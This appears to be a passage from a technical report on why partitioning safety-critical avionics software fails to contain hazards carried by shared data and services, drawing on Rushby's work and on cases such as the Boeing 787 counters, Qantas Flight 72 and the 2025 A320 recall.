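# Why isolating software components does not contain hazards from their interactions and shared data

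## Safety-critical software and the reasons for separating its components

Safety-critical software is software whose misbehaviour can contribute to death, injury or another serious loss. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, sets the throttle in cars, and runs medical and industrial equipment. It rarely comes as a single program. An airliner has, among other programs, an autopilot, an autothrottle that manages engine thrust, and a flight management system that plans the route. Different companies often write these parts, and engineers have long kept them separate so that a mistake in one cannot damage another. Separation also saves money, because only the parts that lives depend on then need the most expensive development. Critics accept that separation blocks some kinds of damage, but they doubt that it covers most of the hazards, because components have to exchange data and commands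 to do their jobs, and problems can also spread through those exchanges.

Civil aviation has unusually explicit rules on all this, and most of the vocabulary below comes from there.

### From error to hazard

Safety engineers distinguish between development errors, faults and failures. A *development error* is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation that is present before the system enters service. A *fault* is the resulting defect in the product, which may have no effect for years. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines a *failure* as an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended. This includes malfunction as well as loss of function, so an airspeed sensor has failed if it reports the wrong speed or reports nothing.

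A *hazard* belongs to the system, not to any one component. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) defines it as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Safety terms vary in meaning between sources, and the FAA's "error" also covers mistakes by pilots and mechanics.

The Boeing 787's generator control units show how an error can lead to a fault, a failure and then a hazard. Each of the airplane's four main units contains a software counter that runs for as long as the unit has power. The error was either choosing a counter too small for the job or not considering how long an airliner might stay switched on. The resulting fault was a counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power. The FAA did not give the counter's size, but 248 days is almost exactly 2³¹ hundredths of a second, so it is probably a signed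 32-bit counter that ticks every hundredth of a second. The failure occurs when the counter overflows and the control unit enters a failsafe mode. If this happened to one unit, three would remain. But if all four started up together, they also overflow together, and the hazard is the resulting loss of all alternating-current power, which can happen in any phase of flight. The FAA warned in the Federal Register (2015) that loss of control could follow.

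Laboratory testing had revealed the problem. The FAA skipped the usual comment period and ordered operators to switch the airplane's power off at least every 120 days, which it estimated would cost one hour's labour, or $85. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced that routine with a requirement to install new software. Each control unit had entered what its designers regarded as a safe state, but the result was dangerous for the airplane as a whole.

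### Assurance levels

Aviation regulators base their requirements on the effects of failures. A manufacturer lists the *failure conditions* its systems could cause, meaning the effects on the airplane and the people in it, and sorts them into five classes of severity. The FAA sets a probability limit for four of them. Each class also corresponds to an assurance level, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains.

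| Failure condition | Typical effects | Limit on average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people; a crew too overloaded to rely on | On the order of 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ | C |
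| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³, with no proof required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

A fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in total. A catastrophic condition exactly at the top limit would have roughly a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet. The FAA also requires that no single failure produce a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is.

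Hourly failure probabilities like these suit hardware that wears out at a measurable rate, but they describe software poorly. The 787's counter was certain to overflow after 248 days of continuous power, and could not overflow sooner. Testing cannot solve this problem either. The FAA acknowledges that for complex or closely integrated systems, engineers may be unable even to determine all the states they would have to test.

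Regulators ask for *development assurance*, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. They require more rigour when the software could cause more severe harm. Australia's defence aviation regulator, DASA, ties the assurance level to the software's "worst credible failure condition". A program that is harmless nearly all the time, but could in one credible case bring down the airplane, therefore belongs at level A. This report calls a component *assured* if its developers worked to a high level, and *less assured* otherwise. The level is evidence about how people built the software, and nobody can convert it into a failure rate with much confidence.

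Testing accounts for part of the extra cost of the top level. DO-178C, the guideline that developers of airborne software normally follow, requires more thorough testing at higher levels. In an invented example, one line of code deploys the thrust reversers if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever, or if a mechanic has selected test mode. At level C, the tests must execute every statement, which takes one test here. At level B, they must also make the whole decision come out both true and false, which takes two. At level A, they must also show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four. The extra tests add up over a large program, and the required reviews by someone other than the author add to the cost.

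How much certification costs grow at higher levels is less clear. Synopsys, which sells a code-analysis tool to this market, put typical costs at $25 to $100 per line of code and wrote that scrutiny of the most critical code can double them. The consultancy AFuzion argued that the step from level C to level B is smaller than it looks, because tests written against the requirements already cover 80 to 90% or more of the branches in the code. Both firms have something to sell. Their claims can both be true because they describe different steps, and neither firm suggests that the higher levels add no cost.

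### One computer per function, or many functions on one

For decades, airliners kept their functions separate almost as a by-product of a *federated architecture*, in which each function has its own computer, usually in several copies so that one can take over from another. The computers exchange little beyond sensor readings and control data. In *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, the computer scientist Rushby (1999) called fault containment inherent in this design because the functions share so little that a fault in one is unlikely to reach the others. As for the data they do exchange, he wrote that engineers can design each function to detect and tolerate a faulty source.

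The obvious drawback of giving each function its own computers is the amount of hardware required. According to Rushby, the major functions of a large airliner in the late 1990s could occupy as many as 50 processors. Primary flight control and displays typically had at least four copies, the autopilot three, flight management two and the autothrottle one. Each computer takes up space and needs power, cooling and maintenance. The spare capacity is also hard to use, because a working autopilot computer cannot replace a failed flight management computer, and a single failed processor may be enough to ground the airplane.

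Separation also created safety problems. It kept a fault in one box from affecting another, but it did not prevent harmful interactions between two boxes that were both working. Thrust and pitch angle affect each other in flight, but the traditional division gave thrust to the autothrottle and pitch to the autopilot, with no higher function to coordinate them. Rushby quoted an engineer, Lambregts, who reported that the two constantly disturbed each other, sometimes making the ride unacceptable in turbulence. Designers responded by adding modes and submodes, and pilots lost track of them. Rushby counted this artificial separation among the causes of the "mode confusion" that investigators have linked to fatal crashes.

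An *integrated architecture*, which aviation engineers call integrated modular avionics, runs many functions on a shared set of computers joined by a shared network. The 787 uses one. The security firm IOActive (2020) described its computing cabinets as having eight general processing modules with the same hardware and core operating system, which host flight management, thrust management, landing gear control and other functions. A spare processor in such a design does not have to be reserved for one function, though in the systems Rushby surveyed the allocation was still fixed at start-up.

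The functions also depend on common services. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) ordered 787 operators to turn the electrical power off and on repeatedly, because after 51 days switched on, the network in the shared core system could stop checking the age of its messages without warning. This failure could affect every function that relies on the check.

### Why sharing a computer raises the assurance level

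Moving functions onto one machine removes the natural barrier between them. A faulty program may monopolise the processor, overwrite another program's memory or send commands to the actuators that program controls. Rushby thought it almost impossible for the other program to protect itself, because its defences would run on the same damaged machine.

Sharing a computer can therefore raise the assurance level a program must meet. Suppose a maintenance logger that would need only level D on its own computer shares one with a level A autopilot. A bug in the logger could now disable the autopilot. Because the logger's worst credible failure is now catastrophic, it must meet level A too, and so must every other program on the computer. Integration was meant to save money, but under these conditions it could easily cost more than separate computers.

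*Partitioning* solves this problem by using hardware and software mechanisms to stop one component from altering another's code, private data, devices or share of resources. With partitions, the logger's bugs can no longer corrupt the autopilot, so level D is enough for the logger again.

Partitioning could save roughly $4 million on a computer with 100,000 lines of code, 20,000 of them in the autopilot. This estimate assumes a price within the Synopsys range, $50 a line for ordinary certified code, and double that for the most critical code. Without partitions, all the code is critical and costs $10 million. With them, the autopilot costs $2 million and the rest $4 million. The saving is probably larger if much of the remaining code is at level D or E, which have far lighter requirements. However, the cost of the partitioning mechanism must be subtracted, and the mechanism must itself meet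 at least the level of the most critical function it protects. If it is in the hardware and the core of the operating system, developers pay for it once rather than for every program.

Partitioning can also improve safety. If everything in the autopilot must meet level A, designers leave out whatever is not strictly essential. This discourages useless extras, but also continuous self-tests and advisory messages to the pilot, which could make the airplane safer. Partitions let designers include such tests and messages at a level appropriate to them.

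Some engineers had suggested that programs might share a computer without partitions if they all met level A. Rushby advised against this. He considered partitioning worthwhile even for programs at the same level, because showing that a program has no unintended effects is generally much harder than showing that it does its intended job. A program that briefly writes into another program's memory may itself keep working normally.

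### Safety as a property of the whole

Regulators certify an airplane as a whole. They do not allow a component to be certified once for use in any airplane, though this would be convenient. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, explained the difficulty with Concorde's tyres. An engineer can specify a tyre by its strength, its durability and the heat it gives off after take-off, but cannot tell from these properties that a disintegrating tyre can pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. The same tyre might not pose this danger on another airplane. Rushby concluded that separate certification in its most general form is infeasible, and developed a narrower version for partitioned software.

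The tyre is one instance of a general claim made by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and the main proponent of the systems-theoretic approach to safety built on that claim. The approach treats safety as an *emergent* property, meaning that it arises from the way components interact in a particular setting and cannot be found by inspecting the parts one by one. Leveson argues that an engineer can measure a valve's reliability in isolation but cannot meaningfully call it safe without knowing about the plant around it. One of her illustrations is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When the landing legs deployed, they produced a spurious signal, which was normal and expected. The software treated the signal as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut the engines down too early. Leveson counts neither part as having failed, because each met its requirements. Conventional engineers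 would accept much of this, and the FAA's rules require manufacturers to consider systems in relation to one another as well as separately. They disagree with Leveson about how much confidence engineers may draw from isolating the parts, and whether the usual analyses find the dangerous interactions that remain.

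## What partitioning guarantees and the argument built on it

Rushby limited the purpose of partitioning to fault containment, meaning that a failure in one partition must not cause a failure in another. He left out hardware breakdowns because partitioning deals only with the extra hazard that sharing a computer creates. If a processor burns out, every function on it stops, but a function with its own computer would be just as exposed, and the remedy in both cases is to run copies on several processors.

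Rushby gave two reasons why regulators cannot avoid this hazard just by forbidding two functions to share a processor when losing both would be catastrophic. A fault that spreads may make the second function misbehave rather than stop, which is often worse. Functions on separate processors may also still share something less obvious, such as the bus that carries their messages.

### Separation in space and in time

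*Spatial partitioning* prevents software in one partition from changing another's code or private data, and from commanding another's devices. It is usually enforced by a memory management unit, hardware between the processor and the memory. Each time a program uses an address, the unit checks it against a table of addresses the current partition may use, and the access fails if the address is not listed. The *kernel*, the innermost part of the operating system, fills in these tables and switches them when it gives the processor to another partition. Most modern processors address devices as if they were memory, so the same tables also prevent a partition from commanding another's devices.

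Some devices can bypass the memory management unit. A disk controller, for example, may write to memory directly, and a faulty program could make it write into another partition's area. Rushby's simplest remedy was to cut or hard-wire some of the controller's address lines so that it can reach only the memory of the partition that owns it. Developers can also do without the memory management unit by adding checks to the program wherever they cannot show in advance that an access is safe. Rushby cited one such scheme whose checks added about 4% to the running time.

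*Temporal partitioning* prevents software in one partition from affecting the service that another receives from shared resources, including how often and how punctually it gets access to them. Suppose the kernel gives a partition 20 milliseconds in every 100. It sets a timer before handing over the processor. If the partition is still running when the time is up, even because it is stuck in an endless loop, an interrupt returns control to the kernel, which starts the next partition on schedule, so other partitions lose no time.

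The timer is less help if the overrunning partition is using a shared device. The kernel can take the device away, but the device may be left in a half-finished state that makes it useless to the other partitions. Rushby concluded that a separate management partition should own such a device and serve the others, rather than letting them share it directly. The service should be designed so that no client can disrupt it for the rest.

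### Two standards for good partitioning

Rushby proposed a "Gold Standard" for judging whether partitioning is good enough. It compares the real system with an imaginary one in which every partition has its own processor and peripherals, and all messages between partitions travel on dedicated lines. Partitioning meets the standard if it contains faults as well as the imaginary system would.

This benchmark is useful to the people who design partitioning mechanisms, but less useful to the people who write the programs, because they cannot test software on an imaginary computer. Rushby therefore added an alternative, which he credited to engineers at the avionics company Collins. It requires software in one partition to behave and perform the same whatever the software in the others does. Under this version, developers can test an autopilot on the real computer with the other partitions empty,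 and the results will still hold when other companies' programs are added.

However, few programs can run alone. An autopilot needs airspeed and altitude data from other partitions, so during the tests some of those partitions must contain stubs, simple stand-ins that produce the expected data. If the alternative standard held literally, the autopilot would behave identically whatever airspeed it received, and would be useless. Rushby therefore wrote that the standard needs a qualification that allows the effects of intended communication and excludes all others, but he did not supply a finished one.

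Rushby looked for help in computer security, where researchers had formalised a similar idea as *noninterference*, which means that nothing A does makes any difference to what B observes. This works well for two partitions that never communicate. Once A may send B a message, the formula can express only that A affects B, so it cannot distinguish the message from an illicit change to B's private data. A more elaborate version represents the message buffer as a third component, C. A may affect C and C may affect B, but A may not affect B directly. He found the extra component artificial, and even with it, the formula does not limit what the message may contain.

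The original Gold Standard needs no such qualification, because its imaginary system already includes the lines on which the messages travel. Each line is a *permitted channel*, a path intended for one partition to send data or commands to another. Because the standard allows these channels, it does not protect against wrong data or commands sent over them. A dedicated wire can carry a wrong airspeed as easily as shared memory can, and a partitioned system that delivers it promptly and unaltered fully meets the standard.

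Rushby's *Partitioning and Protection* uses two definitions from a paper known as CAST-2. Component X is *strictly* protected from Y if nothing Y does affects X's operation, and *safely* protected if nothing Y does affects X's safety properties. If X uses Y's data, it cannot be strictly protected from Y. It can still be safely protected, but only if it responds safely to everything Y could send. Partitioning cannot establish this, so engineers have to show it for each component that receives data.

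### Two partitions and one port

In an invented example, an oil monitor developed to level C shares a processor with a level A thrust controller. The monitor reads the engine oil temperature and writes it to a port, which is a buffer that the controller can read. The controller reduces thrust if the oil is too hot. The two components have no other connection.

The monitor also attaches an expiry time to each reading, as the computer scientist Kopetz proposed and Rushby recommended. If the oil can warm or cool by at most 1% of the sensor's range per second, and the controller needs the value to within 0.5% of that range, the reading is valid for half a second. The controller can then reject expired readings without any information about how oil heats up.

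| Fault in the monitor | What happens | Does partitioning stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to an address in the controller's memory | The memory management unit refuses the access | Yes |
| Tries to operate the fuel valve | The valve's address is not in the monitor's table | Yes |
| Enters an endless loop | The timer ends its turn, and the controller runs on schedule | Yes, but readings stop arriving |
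| Writes garbage to the port | The controller reads garbage | No |
| Reports 90°C when the oil is at 150°C | The controller maintains thrust on an overheating engine | No |
| Reports 150°C when the oil is at 90°C | The controller reduces thrust for no reason | No |
| Puts a new expiry time on an old reading | The controller treats the reading as current | No |

The controller can detect some of the faults that partitioning lets through. A range check will reject most garbage, and the expiry time shows when the monitor has stopped sending readings, although the controller must then work without a current temperature. Rushby required the receiver's developers to assume that the sender may write anything into the buffer whenever it is running. He also wanted a separate buffer for each pair of partitions, because otherwise a third program could overwrite the monitor's readings.

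None of this helps much with a false reading of 90°C. The value is plausible and up to date, and the controller will process it as its specification requires. To detect the error, the controller would need a second sensor or an independent way of estimating the temperature. Running the components on separate computers would not help, because the controller would receive the same number over a wire.

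### Phobos 1, Clementine and the Boeing 787

Rushby's example of a fault that spatial partitioning would stop comes from Phobos 1, a Soviet spacecraft lost on its way to Mars in 1988. In his account, it was lost because a keyboard buffer overflowed into memory that belonged to a critical flight control function. If the keyboard program and the flight control function had been in separate partitions, the memory management unit would have blocked the first write outside the keyboard program's partition.

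That is probably not what happened. According to NASA's *Beyond Earth* (2018), a history of deep space missions, controllers meant to send a routine command to switch on a gamma-ray instrument, but because of a programming error they sent one that turned off the system that kept the spacecraft correctly oriented. The solar panels turned away from the Sun, the spacecraft lost power, and controllers never heard from it again. The Space Review also attributes the loss to a single-character error in an upload from Earth and a lack of safeguards in the spacecraft's operating system. Rushby relied on articles from 1989 and 1990 in *Nature* and *The New Yorker*, and the later accounts seem more likely to be right. If so, the fatal command arrived through the normal command channel, and keeping the programs out of one another's memory would not have saved the spacecraft.

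Clementine, an American spacecraft, is a better example for Rushby's purpose. He reported that a software fault sent garbage over a bus, and a device connected directly to the bus processed it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. A management partition could have blocked the command, but in Rushby's view it would need to check commands actively as well as keep its clients apart. That goes beyond isolation, because someone has to decide in advance which commands are acceptable.

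The 2020 directive on the Boeing 787 concerns a fault in a service that all the partitions share. The airplane's network, which carries all the flight-critical data, could stop checking the age of its messages after 51 days. The FAA was worried that if one of the network's switches then failed as well, old values could reach the displays as if they were valid. Both pilots might see a misleading altitude or attitude. They might also see a misleading airspeed with no indication of a failure, and lose the stall or overspeed warning at the same time. The indications for both engines could also be wrong. The remedy was to cycle the power, at an estimated cost of $85 per airplane each time, or $16,660 for the 196 airplanes on the US register. The FAA described it as interim.

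The displays could show an old airspeed even if every program stayed within its own memory and ran on schedule. The alternative standard doesn't cover this failure, since it concerns only the influence of one partition's software on another's. The system arguably falls short of the original Gold Standard, because dedicated lines would not depend on a common switch or age check. Partitions may share more than a processor. IOActive lists two computing cabinets in the 787's core system, each with its own power modules and network switches, and 21 data concentrators.

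### The containment argument

Engineers who use partitioning to justify lower assurance levels rarely write their reasoning out in full. It can be reconstructed in four premises:

1. A less assured component can do harm only by corrupting another component's memory, devices or share of resources.
2. Partitioning blocks this.
3. An assured component that meets its specification is safe.
4. Separated components fail independently.

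Therefore, only the critical components need high assurance.

The first two premises are meant to make the less assured components harmless, and the third covers the assured ones. The fourth is included because some failures that are tolerable alone are catastrophic in combination. In Rushby's example, a design error in the autothrottle would be serious, but good design should keep it from being catastrophic unless other functions, such as automatic landing, fail at the same time.

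The calculated risk in such cases depends heavily on the failures being independent. Suppose two functions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will occur in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰), which is a tenth of the limit for a catastrophic condition. But if only one failure in 1,000 has a cause that also disables the other function, the joint rate rises to about once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸), which is ten times the limit.

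Critics mainly dispute premise 1, the claim that harm requires corruption. The oil monitor is a counterexample because it can mislead the controller without touching anything that belongs to the controller. A less assured program may also request a harmful action from a more privileged one. Security researchers have devised *integrity policies* to keep unreliable information from contaminating reliable information, but partitioning alone does not impose one. Rushby did not hold premise 1 in this unqualified form either. Rushby's *Composition of Critical Properties* told engineers to worry about "unintended consequences of intended interaction channels", particularly when there are faults or malice.

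Premise 2, that partitioning works, depends on the kernel and the hardware. The Magellan spacecraft's kernel had a flaw that could leave important data in an inconsistent state if an interrupt came at the wrong moment. A program got stuck in a loop that only reset the watchdog timer, the device meant to detect such loops, and other components had to rescue the spacecraft. Processors have flaws too. Rushby cited a count of 102 reported bugs in versions of Intel's 80x86 design up to 1995, and some commodity processors reportedly had instructions that let an ordinary program halt the machine. Compliance with ARINC 653, the usual interface standard for partitioned avionics, does not assure robust partitioning, according to a warning in the standard quoted by Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools. These problems are serious, but they are a less fundamental objection than the others because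 better kernels and hardware could in principle remove them.

Leveson objects to premise 3, which infers that a component is safe because it meets its specification. The software on Mars Polar Lander met its requirements but shut the engines down too early. An assured component can likewise issue a dangerous command because its requirements include that command, and isolating the component does not change those requirements.

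As for premise 4, partitioning removes only one cause of joint failure, the spread of a fault from one component to another. Two components may still fail together because they depend on the same faulty service, as in the 787's network, or because they share a development error (a common mode error). Physical separation does not prevent such joint failures. The 787's four generator control units were separate boxes, but they would all have shut down together after 248 days.

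Conventional engineers have a reasonable reply to the attack on premise 1. They set a component's level by its worst credible failure, and wrong output counts as a failure. If a false oil temperature could bring down the airplane and nothing else would catch it, the monitor should not have been assigned level C. On this view, a less assured component may still cause harm through its ports, but analysts have examined each port and found the possible harm small enough for the level. This argument is better than the four-premise one. It also moves much of the burden from the partitions to the analysts, who must find every dangerous message and every dangerous combination of messages before they assign the levels.

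Partitioning does make the analysts' task easier. The kernel will stop a stray write or an endless loop even if nobody foresaw the bug that caused it, and such faults are very hard to rule out by testing. Partitioning also leaves fewer interactions to examine. Ten programs on one unprotected computer form 90 ordered pairs, and in each pair the first program could damage the second through almost any address in memory. If the same programs run in partitions joined by 12 ports, the analysts have 12 direct channels to examine, plus the services that all ten share. They also have to follow chains of channels, because a wrong value from one program can lead a second to send a wrong command to a third.

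## Sound components that act on wrong data

The thrust controller in the earlier example would keep full thrust on an overheating engine even if its developers had proved the program correct. The proof would still be valid, but it would depend on assumptions that the oil monitor's false reading violates.

### Correct if the inputs are right

Computer scientists often state such a proof in the form {P} C {Q}, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. It means that if condition P (the *precondition*) holds when program C starts, and C finishes, then condition Q (the *postcondition*) holds afterwards. For a routine that computes square roots, P might be that the input is not negative, and Q that the output multiplied by itself gives the input, apart from a small rounding error. If another program passes it −4, the proof doesn't apply, and the routine may return nonsense while still being correct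 in the sense its developers proved.

For the thrust controller, Q might be that thrust comes down within a second whenever the oil is hotter than 140°C. P would then require at least that the temperature reading is within the sensor's range, no more than half a second old, and close to the oil's real temperature. The controller can check the range and age itself. Whether the reading is close to the real temperature depends on the engine, the sensor and the wiring, so no proof about the controller's code can establish it.

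Certification is also conditional, though its conditions are harder to find. Tests cover the inputs that testers supplied, and reviewers compare the code with requirements written with certain inputs in mind. A change in the system around the code can break these assumptions about inputs even when the code stays the same, as happened on the Ariane 501 rocket.

### Which checks catch which errors

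Rushby divides data errors into wrong values and values sent at the wrong time, but engineers designing the checks need a finer division.

| Kind of bad data | Example | Check that catches it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of range | Oil at 900°C | Fixed upper and lower limits | Any wrong value inside the limits |
| Stale | A reading from ten minutes ago | An expiry time, or a counter that must advance | An old reading with a new expiry time |
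| Mislabelled | Oil pressure sent as oil temperature | A checksum that covers the label and the value together | A mix-up that happens before the sender computes the checksum |
| Plausible but false | 90°C when the oil is at 150°C | Comparison with an independent sensor or estimate | An error that both sources share |

A range check catches a mislabelled value only if the value also happens to be out of range. An oil pressure of 60 pounds per square inch, mislabelled as a temperature, could be read as 60°C, which is within the acceptable range.

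Engineers often add a rate check, which rejects a reading that has changed faster than the real quantity could. Suppose the oil sensor covers −50°C to 200°C. The earlier limit of 1% of the range per second is 2.5°C per second, so with two readings a second the controller rejects any jump of more than 1.25°C. The oil starts to warm from 90°C by 0.1°C per second, and the sensor starts to drift downwards at the same time and rate. Ten minutes later the oil is at 150°C, but the sensor still reads 90°C, an error of 60°C. Every reading passes the checks because it is fresh, within range and the same as the one before.

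Tightening the limit does not solve this. If the designers set it below the fastest real change, the controller will reject good readings when the oil heats up quickly, which is when accurate readings matter most. A test for frozen sensors might detect the flat reading, but a slightly faster or slower drift would pass that test too.

With a second sensor, a controller that tolerates a disagreement of up to 5°C would detect the drift after 50 seconds, when the oil has reached only 95°C. But it could not determine which sensor was wrong. Three sensors allow a vote, although two that have frozen at the same value can outvote a good one. Rushby wrote that selecting among redundant values raises "a host of delicate issues, understood by very few", and complained that the resulting designs are often homespun.

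Designers must also decide what a component does after it rejects a reading. Rushby gives the example of the Eclipse 500, a small jet. In 2008, a pilot landing one in Chicago pushed the throttle levers forward so hard that their position signals went beyond the permitted range. The engine controls rejected the signals and held the last valid setting, which was close to full power. The pilots had to shut down an engine to land. The range check had correctly identified the data as invalid, but the controls' response created the hazard.

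### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose-down, throwing almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the accident to false data from one unit and a gap in the filter that should have removed them.

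The data concerned the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls. The A330 has three air data units, and each sends its own value to the flight control computers. The software in both the air data units and the flight control computers had to meet the highest level of the standard then in force. The accident therefore shows that one component can send false data to another even when the software in both was assured to the highest level. The air data unit's software even had 12 partitions, each with its own fixed areas of memory.

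#### How an altitude became an angle

About two minutes before the airplane pitched down, unit 1 began to send brief wrong values, or spikes. It marked its wrong air data as valid. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots received many warnings, most of them false.

The unit sends each value as a 32-bit word. Eight bits form a label that identifies the quantity, 19 hold the value, and others hold the status and a parity bit, which lets the receiver detect some transmission errors. The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably put one quantity's value under another's label. At 37,000 feet, the altitude word has a 1 in the positions worth 32,768 and 4,096 feet. In an angle-of-attack word, those positions are worth 45° and 5.625°, which add up to 50.625°, the exact value of the first spike on the flight recorder. The remaining 136 feet fall in positions worth too little for the recorder to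 store.

The evidence is strongest for the Mach number, where 88% of the recorded spikes matched the altitude at that moment. For the angle of attack, some later spikes did not match the altitude, so the investigators were more cautious.

The usual checks could not catch this error. The unit added the parity bit after assembling the word, so the parity was correct. It also checked ranges, but at an earlier stage, and the investigators found that most of the spikes would have passed a range test anyway.

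#### The gap in the filter

For most quantities, the flight control computers used the middle one of the three values, so that one bad unit could not affect the result. Angle of attack was an exception. Sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage, and both can be wrong when the airplane flies slightly sideways, in which case they would outvote a correct sensor 1. Airbus therefore used this procedure:

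1. The computer compared the three values 25 times a second. If one stayed too far from the middle value for more than one second, the computer ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. In normal operation, the computer averaged values 1 and 2 and limited how fast the result could change.
3. If value 1 or 2 moved too far from the middle value, the computer held its last good result for 1.2 seconds.
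4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, it took the average of the current values 1 and 2 once, without comparing them with value 3 or limiting the change. It then returned to normal operation.

The hold worked for a single short spike, which ended before the hold did. It also worked for a lasting error, because the computer rejected the unit after one second, before the hold ended. It failed if one spike started the hold and disappeared within a second, and another spike was present exactly when the hold ended.

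On Flight 72, the true angle of attack was about 2.3° and the spike was 50.6°, so the computer accepted their average, about 26°. When the spike ended, the rate limit, which was supposed to keep false values out, slowed the result's return to the true angle.

Two automatic functions responded to the apparent stall, one moving the elevators by 4° and the other by 6°, for a total of 10° nose-down. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's sidestick had no effect on the airplane's pitch. The airplane descended 690 feet before the crew recovered. A larger error might have done less harm, because an accepted angle above 30° would have switched off one of the two functions.

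The flight control computers had several defences against their own faults. Each had two channels that performed the same calculation and compared results, and a separate team had written the software for each channel. But both channels received the spikes. They sampled the data at slightly different moments, so their results differed enough to make computer 1 give up control of the elevators. Computer 2 took over, received data from the same faulty unit, and pitched the airplane down again less than three minutes after the first time.

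The recorder did not store every value the computers received, so the exact pattern of spikes is a reconstruction. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first pitch-down when the later spike lasted 400 milliseconds beyond the end of the hold. Reproducing the second pitch-down required a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes. Simulations also ruled out turbulence and the pilots' inputs as causes.

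#### Why the assessment missed it

The filter's original design, taken from the A320, had no hold. On a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were briefly wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct sensor 1. Airbus redesigned the filter to solve this problem and added the 1.2-second hold, but the redesign created the gap.

The safety assessment listed a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract and classified it as hazardous. But the analysts identified only one cause, two air data units being wrong at the same time, which they calculated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Airbus had assumed that the filter could handle any problem in a single unit, and the ATSB found no evidence that anyone had written this assumption into the specification or the assessment. The supplier's failure analysis did not include repeated spikes. The specification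 given to the supplier did not describe how other systems would use the data, because combining the systems was Airbus's job.

The ATSB noted that this was the only such event in over 28 million flight hours, which is within the certification limit for a hazardous condition. Airbus's own target was stricter, at one event per billion flight hours. If the airplane had just met that target, the chance of at least one event in 28 million hours would have been about 3%. One event is weak evidence, but it suggests that the calculated probability was too low because the analysts had left out the cause of this event.

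This was a simple design error in the flight control computer, but stricter requirements might not have prevented it. The ATSB doubted that a requirement to withstand every failure of a single unit would have helped, because Airbus already thought the filter met that requirement. The investigators had more confidence in systematically trying all types of input in each mode of the filter, especially when it changes modes, which they thought would probably have exposed the gap.

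#### The fix

Airbus first told pilots to switch off a unit that showed these symptoms. When another A330's unit failed in the same way that December, the crew switched off its air data after 28 seconds and the airplane did not pitch down. Airbus then removed the 1.2-second hold from the software, added more comparisons between the three values, and made the computers reject a unit whose values oscillate.

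Northrop Grumman, which made the air data unit, tried checking the labels and values the unit sent against the expected ones. These checks slowed the unit's most frequent tasks, so the company improved an existing transmission test instead. Nobody found what triggered the fault, which had occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, twice in the same unit.

### The A320 recall of November 2025

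Data can also become wrong inside the computer that uses them. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising in smooth air between Cancún and Newark when its nose dropped. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants received minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board records.

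The suspected component was one of the elevator and aileron computers, which turn pilot or autopilot commands into movements of the control surfaces. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Around 6,000 aircraft needed changes, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). European and American regulators issued emergency orders on 28 November. Most of the airplanes needed only a quick software change, but about 1,000 older ones needed new hardware, according to a news agency's sources in Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025).

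The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) attributes the susceptibility to a software update, so the hardware was not the whole problem. Its order banned the computer with software version L104 and required a unit with version L103+. A replacement order, EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026), keeps those requirements, defines the affected computers more clearly and accepts some other computers as replacements. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) likewise requires operators to replace or modify the affected computers.

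The accident investigators have been more cautious about the cause. They released a preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. NTSB Reports lists the investigation as ongoing and the computer's software design as a "possible contributing factor". AeroXplorer's *JetBlue Passengers Sue Airbus Over Terrifying Mid-Air Software Glitch* reports that passengers have sued, disputing the radiation explanation and blaming defective design. Both explanations could be true, because particles from space constantly strike aircraft electronics and designers are supposed to allow for them.

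If radiation did change a stored value, partitioning could not have stopped it. A memory management unit checks the addresses that programs use, but a particle can change a memory cell without any program accessing it. Checking the data on arrival would not have helped either if they were changed later. The defences have to be in the memory and in the way the program uses it. They include memory that detects and corrects changed bits, several copies of each important value, and frequent rewriting of the settings that control the processor. An article published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) suggests that the new software version contained functions that the other channels did not cross-check and lacked protections such as triple copies of critical data, though its author acknowledges that this is a guess.

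Radiation may also have contributed to the Qantas accident. The two air data units known to have produced spikes had processor modules that lacked the error correction used in later units. The ATSB could neither confirm nor rule out a particle strike as the trigger.

### Rules for what may cross a boundary

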